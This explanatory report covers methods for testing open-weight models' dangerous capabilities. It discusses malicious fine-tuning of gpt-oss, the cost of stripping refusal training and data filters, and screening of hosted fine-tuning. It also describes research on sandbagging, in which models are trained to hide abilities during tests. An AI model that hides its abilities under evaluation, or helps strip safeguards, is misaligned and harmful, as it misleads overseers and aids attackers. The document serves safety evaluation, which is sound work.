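A "strong individual" here is an expert at the 80th percentile. The one-point lead over o3 means little, since some of the tests have margins of error several points wide. In the model card, OpenAI lists o3 as the best model on the tacit-knowledge test as well. The paper's scores come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card's come from the released version, so the two sets are not exactly comparable.

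The model did well on written knowledge but poorly at working out why an experiment had failed. Novices may well need the most help with practical troubleshooting, so the two protocol test results are more reassuring than a single average would be.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests covering work with human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include. In a wider assessment that also included experts questioning the model by hand, SecureBio ranked it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

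The team also tried using more computing time on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. This majority vote did not improve results on either the tacit-knowledge or the troubleshooting test. Voting removes random mistakes, but it can't help when most of the copies make the same mistake.

Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Both are much easier for an attacker to copy than specialist training. The seven-figure budget therefore seems to have improved the model less than these two cheap steps did, although OpenAI's specialist dataset was small and a larger one might have helped more.

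### Cybersecurity: little gain from training

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the professional capture-the-flag challenges by less than the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The team also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model succeeded on any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded when testers supplied a rough plan, while OpenAI reports in the card that none did. This disagreement does not change the result on OpenAI's main measure, which was success without hints.

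The steps that had helped in biology made no difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. After training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures were lapses in general competence, in which the model ran commands that took too long, used tools incorrectly, or abandoned promising approaches. Training on hacking exercises did little to fix these lapses.

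Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, including fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. The standard measure is pass@k, the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate how far repetition could go, the team fitted this curve to their results:

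pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and a model with a 20% chance per attempt would solve about 93% of challenges within 12 attempts. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the figure falls to about 54%. From the fitted curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. A well-funded group searching copies of open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but a group attacking a live system would risk alerting the defenders long before it had made that many.

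OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain even after fine-tuning.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its method: SecureBio, the AI-testing organisation METR, and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and had an hour to question the team. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent.

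Some of these changed the experiment. OpenAI added training material on debugging protocols, created a protocol test that was not available online, updated a virology test and tried stronger scaffolds for cybersecurity. Others improved the reporting. For instance, the team separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, and specified who the human experts were.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and explained why. One was to sample several answers on every test and keep the best, which OpenAI thought would add little to the partial trials it had already run. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it imperfectly covers real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a signal that no other test did.

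The remaining proposal was to score open and closed models in combination, since an attacker might use a closed model for every question it will answer and an open model only for those it refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, so there were few refusals for an open model to cover. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those questions, but it also exposes a weakness in the tests, because questions harmless enough for a closed model to answer can't show how useful an open model would be for requests that closed models refuse.

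The model card doesn't list the other eight recommendations that OpenAI declined. Even so, the review was worthwhile because it led to new data and new tests before the release. Other developers should allow more than an hour for questions and publish every recommendation along with their response to it.

### How a low score can mislead

Simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights. Tse and colleagues describe it as giving a tighter "upper bound", but a better attacker may extract more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability for several reasons. Their datasets were small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training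 data.

The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly and on the tests ranking the two models by their real danger. Even a small error could have mattered, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology, and a model only slightly better than o3 might have reached that level too.

The comparison with open models has a different problem, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. They did test one browsing product, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to gauge what a browser might add. Leaving the rivals as they were probably made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, since the same work would have improved them too. That error is on the cautious side for deciding how much one release adds to what attackers already have. But the published scores may understate how dangerous all these open-weight models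 are in absolute terms.

The tests were substitutes for the real activity. The High threshold for biology concerns whether a novice could create a biological threat, but the evidence consists of written questions, most of them harmless enough that the unmodified gpt-oss rarely refused to answer. A model that scores well could still fail to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, and one that scores poorly on debugging protocols could still help with a step the tests did not cover.

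Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026).

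The study also left out AI self-improvement, the third category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss was far from High in this category and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change its general skill at long tasks by much. OpenAI tested the released and helpful-only versions on software and research tasks but did not train the model to do better at them. The study therefore addresses point (D) of SB 1047, the risk from post-training modifications, but leaves point (E), the use of the model to modify or create others, largely untested. The prediction about self-improvement was reasonable for a 2025 model, but a developer with a stronger model should test it.

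### Open-weight releases in 2026

Tse and colleagues say that developers should treat capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards. The public accounts of several large releases in 2026 do not describe a malicious fine-tuning test, although the developers may have run one without reporting it.

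The British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights became public. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they compared it with closed American models whose safeguards they had disabled, but they describe no fine-tuned version of Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

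That one success is a reason not to apply the gpt-oss cybersecurity result to newer models. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and an attacker training gpt-oss directly on OpenAI's simulated networks would have had none at first. Kimi K3 succeeds occasionally without any extra training, and further training might make those successes much more frequent. The institutes' test does not show how much an attacker could gain from such training. It also had no active defenders, so a model that reliably succeeded on it might still fail against a well-protected company.

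Meta's card for its small open-weight model Muse Glimmer, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, offers the full weights for "fine-tuning and research" but does not describe a malicious fine-tuning test. The announcement of Muse Spark Open does not describe one either. Meta rated Muse Glimmer "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk after running its own tests. For cybersecurity, it inferred the same rating because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received that rating. The inference holds for the two models as Meta trained them, but it is less secure after the release because anyone can now fine-tune Muse Glimmer for hacking. Outsiders had no access to the first Muse Spark's weights.

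Repeating the gpt-oss study now would require newer comparison models. The table gives the percentages Meta reports for three of the SecureBio tests. The open-model scores come from the Muse Glimmer card, and the closed-model scores come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of Muse Spark.

| Model | Weights | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology troubleshooting |
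|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 58.9 | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 50.6 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Open | 45.9 | 48.7 | 33.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Open | 41.5 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.9 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 48.0 | 64.3 | 46.9 |
| Muse Spark | Closed | 54.4 | 55.7 | 49.7 |

If Meta ran both sets of tests the same way, Kimi K3 beats all three closed models on molecular biology and comes within five points of the best of them on the other two tests. Nothing in the card indicates that anyone had fine-tuned Kimi K3 for biology first.

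None of these closed models can automatically replace o3 as the reference model. OpenAI could use o3 because it had judged o3 to be below its level of concern even without refusals. Muse Spark without its safeguards was already at Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, so an open model that scores just below it might still be dangerous. These scores do not show that Kimi K3 has reached Meta's high-risk level, which depends on more than three question sets, but a tester can no longer treat "weaker than the best closed model" as evidence of safety. The reference model's developer has to have tested it with refusals removed and found it to be below the threshold. If no such model is strong enough to be a useful comparison, testers will have to rely more on human experts and on trials that measure how much the model being tested helps people do the work.

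A staged release gives developers time to test malicious fine-tuning while they can still withhold the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not say in their summary whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

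## Measuring how much modification the safeguards survive

A malicious fine-tuning test estimates how dangerous a model can become, but not how much work an attacker must do to make it that dangerous. That work hardly matters if the model stays below the level of concern even without safeguards, but if the model exceeds that level, the case for releasing its weights depends on how few people could undo the safeguards.

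Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard survives. Researchers usually report it as a number of fine-tuning steps. In each step, the attacker runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The number of steps means little by itself, because a batch may hold eight short examples or a thousand long ones, and an attack that fails at one setting may succeed much sooner at another. Harmful ability also tends to return gradually. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that a safeguard has no clear breaking point.

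### Plotting harm against the attacker's costs

A curve showing how much harmful ability an attacker can get for a given budget is more useful than a pass or fail. For each budget b, the tester finds:

H(b) = the highest harmful-capability score from any attack that costs at most b and preserves at least 90% of the model's general ability

The curve never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use any attack that a smaller budget allows. Testers should also measure the same model without the safeguard, to see how much ability there is to recover. They can then find the budget at which the curve crosses the level of concern and compare it with the budgets of the attackers they have in mind.

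Two attacks that cost the same can be very different, so testers should record what went into each one:

- the number of steps, the batch size and the total tokens processed;
- the number of distinct training examples, and the cost of finding or writing them;
- the computing used, including failed attempts;
- the skill needed, such as whether a published tool was enough;
- the general ability that the model lost.

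The 90% limit comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of tamper resistance. *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, searching only for the most harmful answers cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests, but its help would probably have been of little use.

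### Refusal training

Refusal training is the weakest of the common safeguards against an attacker who has the weights. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of its general ability.

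The safeguards of a larger model held up no better. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model for ordinary business can accidentally weaken its safeguards.

These scores show that the refusals are gone, but not whether the instructions would work. A tester still needs the capability tests from the malicious fine-tuning study to judge how much danger the refusals were preventing.

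Novices can skip these attacks by downloading models that others have already altered. Some are text models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found others that people fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer preparing a new release should therefore look for altered copies of its previous models and test them too.

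### Training meant to resist tampering

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating attacks during training. The best-known method is TAR, which adjusts the model so that later harmful fine-tuning works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

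Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model published by its creators. Its worst score under attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. At least part of the apparent safety may therefore have come from making the model less capable in general.

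The team also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's creators recommended. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability.

The measured protection from a defence called Booster depends heavily on the choice of attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every version of Booster they tried scored at least 0.82. A curve of score against attack budget would show both results, with good protection at the smallest budgets and then a steep rise in the score.

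Hossain and colleagues report that an earlier version of Casper and colleagues' survey found that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent teams have found that the best methods survive only several hundred. A developer's own figure is therefore weak evidence until independent teams have searched for a better attack. They need enough time and computing power to vary the settings, since a single standard attack may be one the defence was built to stop.

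### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can instead filter the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested how well the effects of this filtering survive fine-tuning.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. A less strict filter used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents to the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing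 as training the model.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that are harmless enough to publish. When the questions did not list the possible answers, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general ability did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the filtered subject, in two passes. The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the post-training safeguards tested for comparison. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

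O'Brien and colleagues present the headline figure of 10,000 steps as the amount of training that the models resisted. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead describe it as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. A full curve avoids this ambiguity by showing how much ability had returned at each point in training.

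The experiment may also have favoured the filter. The team drew its list of forbidden terms from the same documents it later used for the attack, and those documents and the test questions both came from the WMDP project. A developer filtering for a real weapons topic would not know in advance what an attacker would train on or ask about.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They answered well when the team included a relevant scientific abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Testers should therefore combine the two attacks, since anyone with the weights can do both.

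Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but that removing a niche topic, or removing toxic text to change the model's behaviour, does not. They note that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Their survey lists 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models, including whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

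### What the attack on Deep Ignorance would cost

At six operations per parameter per token, an attack of 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × 6.9×10^9 × 3×10^8 ≈ 1.2×10^19 operations

An H100 chip running at 4×10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, would do this in 31,000 seconds, or under nine hours. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, the attack would cost about $35. The rate implied by SB 1047's thresholds, 10^18 operations per dollar, gives only $12, which understates the cost of fine-tuning by a factor of about three.

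The actual runs were close to this estimate. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from the hardware use that O'Brien and colleagues reported that one full run took about 10 hours on an H200, a similar chip with more memory, and cost $50. The forum essay's cost figure of about $200 is roughly what the study's four fine-tuning runs would have cost together.

These figures leave out most of the attacker's work:

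- **Data.** The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and truly dangerous data could be harder still to obtain.
- **Expertise.** Someone has to set up the training and recognise whether it worked. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, which would make this less of an obstacle.
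- **Failed attempts.** An attacker who tried 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack, would spend about $2,000 at $50 a run.

Needing more training steps does little to hinder an attacker because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Filtering protects best where good training data is scarce, so a tester should find out what data is publicly available before relying on filtering.

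### Filters on biological models

Much of the data on viruses is public. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data to make the model less useful for designing human pathogens.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the missing ability. They used four H100 chips to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses, and kept another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

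They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. They also tested how well each version could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance, and 1 is perfect.

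| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training genomes | Perplexity on the 12 unseen genomes | Immune-escape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The large improvement on the training genomes could be mostly memorisation. On unseen genomes, the model improved much less, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant. The immune-escape result is better evidence that some general ability came back, but EVEscape, a specialised tool, scored 0.8 on the same task. Black and colleagues also shortened the amount of DNA the model could process at once, which may have limited its performance. They did not test whether it could generate new viral sequences.

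The study shows that a small set of genomes can restore some ability, but it doesn't show how much of the ability removed by the filter came back. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering. A developer that can't afford to train an unfiltered copy of a large model could instead train filtered and unfiltered copies of a smaller one.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports a separate test of Evo 2, in which fine-tuning quickly recovered some excluded knowledge. Training on some species helped the model with others in the same genus. The filtered model may also have retained dangerous signals that a linear probe, a small statistical model trained on Evo 2's internal activity, could read without fine-tuning. A test of only the model's ordinary outputs would miss these signals.

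### Larger models and cheaper computing

Filtering might protect large models better than small ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

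The 7,000-fold figure measures how much ability the filter removed before any attack, not how much harder the ability is to restore. In their fine-tuning attacks, Rathi and Radford found the filtered models ten times more robust than models treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

To measure the cost of undoing data filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table shows the cost of restoring two abilities, based on the study's assumptions about chip speed and price.

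| Parameters | Restoring prediction of missing parts of viral proteins | Restoring prediction of the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The middle column covers viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses, for which the models regained their ability slowly. For the 650-million-parameter model, recovering the same ability for dangerous pathogens cost less than half as much. The figures exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

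As the model grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost in the middle column grew roughly 32- to 83-fold. If that relationship continued, restoring a 300-billion-parameter model would cost about $10,000 to $70,000, which would stop a novice but not the funded group. However, this estimate is a long extrapolation from small models of a single design, each trained only once. Maiwald and colleagues also found, contrary to Rathi and Radford, that the share of the original training that an attacker must repeat grew with model size.

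Safeguards become cheaper to undo as the cost of computing falls and algorithms improve. The forum essay estimates that hardware alone makes a given amount of computing 1.4 times cheaper each year, and that better algorithms raise the combined improvement to about 4.2 times. At the faster rate, undoing a safeguard would have to cost about $700,000 today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. That rate may exaggerate how quickly an existing model becomes cheaper to fine-tune, because it describes the cost of training a new model to a given level. But an attacker could train a new model instead, so a safeguard can protect an ability at most until that ability becomes affordable to build from scratch.

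### Testing a hosted fine-tuning service

A test of a hosted fine-tuning service should cover all the controls the company would normally use: screening customers' data, refusing jobs, repairing finished models and closing accounts.

Testers can begin by checking how well the company screens customers' data. They should submit harmful and harmless datasets, including some written to get past the screen, and measure how many harmful ones it accepts and how many harmless ones it rejects. Hossain and colleagues report that researchers have shown harmful training can pass such screening. The company should therefore also test the model that results from each training job, even when the data looked clean.

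That second test should compare the fine-tuned model with the original on refusals, dangerous capability and general ability. It should include fine-tuning jobs from ordinary customers, since harmless training can weaken refusals too. Testers should run it with and without the company's filters on prompts and answers, so that a strong filter doesn't hide a badly weakened model. A finite set of questions will miss some behaviour, so the company should keep monitoring the model after it passes.

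Here, each attempt also risks exposing the attacker. If the screen catches 90% of harmful datasets and attempts are independent, an attacker will need ten attempts on average. That is a serious obstacle if the company checks customers' identities and closes accounts after a detection, but a minor one if anyone can open a new account in minutes. The company should therefore report how much money the testers spent, how many accounts they used, and how many of those accounts it detected.

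## Allowing for better tools, scaffolds and methods that appear after the test

An attacker can get more out of a model without changing its weights, by using a better prompt, a new tool, a better scaffold or more computing time. People keep inventing such improvements after a model's release. Testers can measure the effect of those that exist at the time of the test, but they have to allow for later ones by leaving a safety margin between the measured score and the level of concern.

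### How unchanged weights score higher

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A user can include a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step before answering. Writing out the steps helps because the model produces one token at a time, and everything it has already written becomes input for the next token. Tools supply what the weights lack, such as current information from a browser or exact arithmetic from a code interpreter. A scaffold lets the model use those tools over many steps and try again after a failure.

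A model can use extra computing time to reason for longer or to make more attempts. More attempts help only if someone can pick out a good one. This is easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether an attempt got into the system. There is no such quick check for a virus-growing recipe, so a thousand candidate recipes may be little more useful than one.

Testers should measure these additions one at a time and then together, because they affect each other. A scaffold that plans long tasks achieves little if the model has no command line, and a prompt that helps a bare model may conflict with the instructions built into a scaffold. Four additions make 16 possible combinations, but a team that can't run them all can get most of the information from ten: the bare model, each addition alone, each set of three, and all four together.

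Testers should run the test with several amounts of computing time, such as 1, 10 and 100 times the normal budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found its ceiling and should report how fast the score was rising.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once it has an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then:

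compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a scaffold lifts a model trained with 10^25 operations to the level of a plain model trained with 5×10^25, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In such cases, the gain, expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, is at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 candidate answers to each maths problem, and a second model chose among them. The pair outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

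| Enhancement | Type of task | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | The same |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Coding | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
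| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Maths | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Taking 1,000 times as many samples | Coding | Over 100 | None | 1,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Maths | Over 67 | About 10% | The same |

Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train many models to reason step by step and use tools, so applying the old figures to a new model could count the same improvement twice.

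The metric also has faults. Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning, because the large model in that comparison had been trained on too little data for its size. A figure can also be high only because extra training hardly helps on a particular test. If a scaffold lets a model do something no bare model of any size can do, C′ does not exist. When the team fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute, they estimated a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting. They considered some of the estimates from this method implausibly high.

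*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concluded that the data were insufficient to project these gains and called for direct measurements on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* showed that controlled experiments are possible by measuring the gain from improved training methods on a scaled-down copy of GPT-2. It also distinguished methods that help at every size from those whose benefit depends on scale, so a developer can't assume that a gain measured on a small model holds for a large one.

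### Prompts and scaffolds on newer models

Step-by-step prompting removed about the same share of errors on three successive models, although its gain in percentage points shrank. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports gains of 5, 5 and 2 percentage points, the last on GPT-5. GPT-5 already got 97 of the 100 sample problems right, which left little room to improve. On the full set of 1,317 problems, the prompt cut GPT-5's errors from 79 to 48, a reduction of 39%, compared with 36% and 42% on the two earlier models.

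A more elaborate prompt worked best on the two earlier models, but on GPT-5 it did worse than the simple prompt and no better than using no special prompt. Testers who reuse the prompt that worked best on an earlier model may therefore underestimate what a newer one can do.

Scaffolds show a similar pattern. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of AI agents doing machine-learning engineering, found that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent helped little and often made results worse. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that developers now train models inside coding-agent loops, which teaches the models what those scaffolds used to supply. The choice of scaffold can still matter. In PostTrainBench, a test of agents that train other models, most models did better in their developer's own scaffold than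 in an open-source one.

Weaker models may gain more from better scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, then tested it on 3,900 questions about what people know and believe. Scaffolds that the small model wrote for itself raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and scaffolds written by stronger models raised it more. The best ones tended to keep a record of who believed what and to pass predictable sub-problems to ordinary code. It would not matter to an attacker if the scaffold did part of the task for the model.

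A released open-weight model may become more capable whenever someone publishes a stronger model that can write scaffolds for it. A developer can get some idea of this effect by having the strongest available model build scaffolds for the model under test.

### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

A test may also miss something that the model can already do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's full ability and the performance a test draws out. Testers can't normally measure this gap, because they don't know the full ability. Researchers have got around this by hiding an ability in a model and checking which methods bring it back.

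In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code like a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was absent. The team then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

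On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because each example carries less information. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. When the team had no good solutions but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked, as long as the solutions they started from were not too poor.

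Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the experiment as a contest between two teams, where "sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests and gave some of the five distracting habits, such as switching languages. The other team had to identify the underperformers. It spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three of the other models.

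The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both underperformers to their full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. But these errors matter less in a safety test, where the aim is to find out how well the model can perform, regardless of why it had underperformed.

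Two other kinds of training did not reveal the hidden abilities. The first taught the models to stop refusing, and its failure shows that a helpful-only model can still score below its real ability. The second used tasks on which the models were not underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one locked ability could unlock others, even those behind a different password. The results may be compatible, because their training included a locked ability.

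Before recording a final score, testers should therefore fine-tune the model briefly on a few correct solutions to the same kind of task, and keep those tasks out of the final test. The computing costs almost nothing, but for weapons work an expert has to write the solutions and keep them secure. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't do this and must rely on methods that failed in the contest.

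Both experiments used an artificial lock, which may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in some other way. Taylor and colleagues also used tests with clear right answers, and both of their underperformers came from the same original model. The method is least reliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations. It also recovers only what the model can already do, so it doesn't estimate what a new tool or scaffold would add.

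### An invented example of a margin

Suppose a model scores 42 on a test of dangerous capability, the level of concern is 60, and each tenfold rise in training compute adds 12 points. All these numbers are invented. A compute-equivalent gain of G then adds 12 × log10(G) points:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Points added | New score | Points left below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 50.4 | 9.6 |
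| 20 | 15.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| About 32 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 24.0 | 66.0 | None: 6 above |

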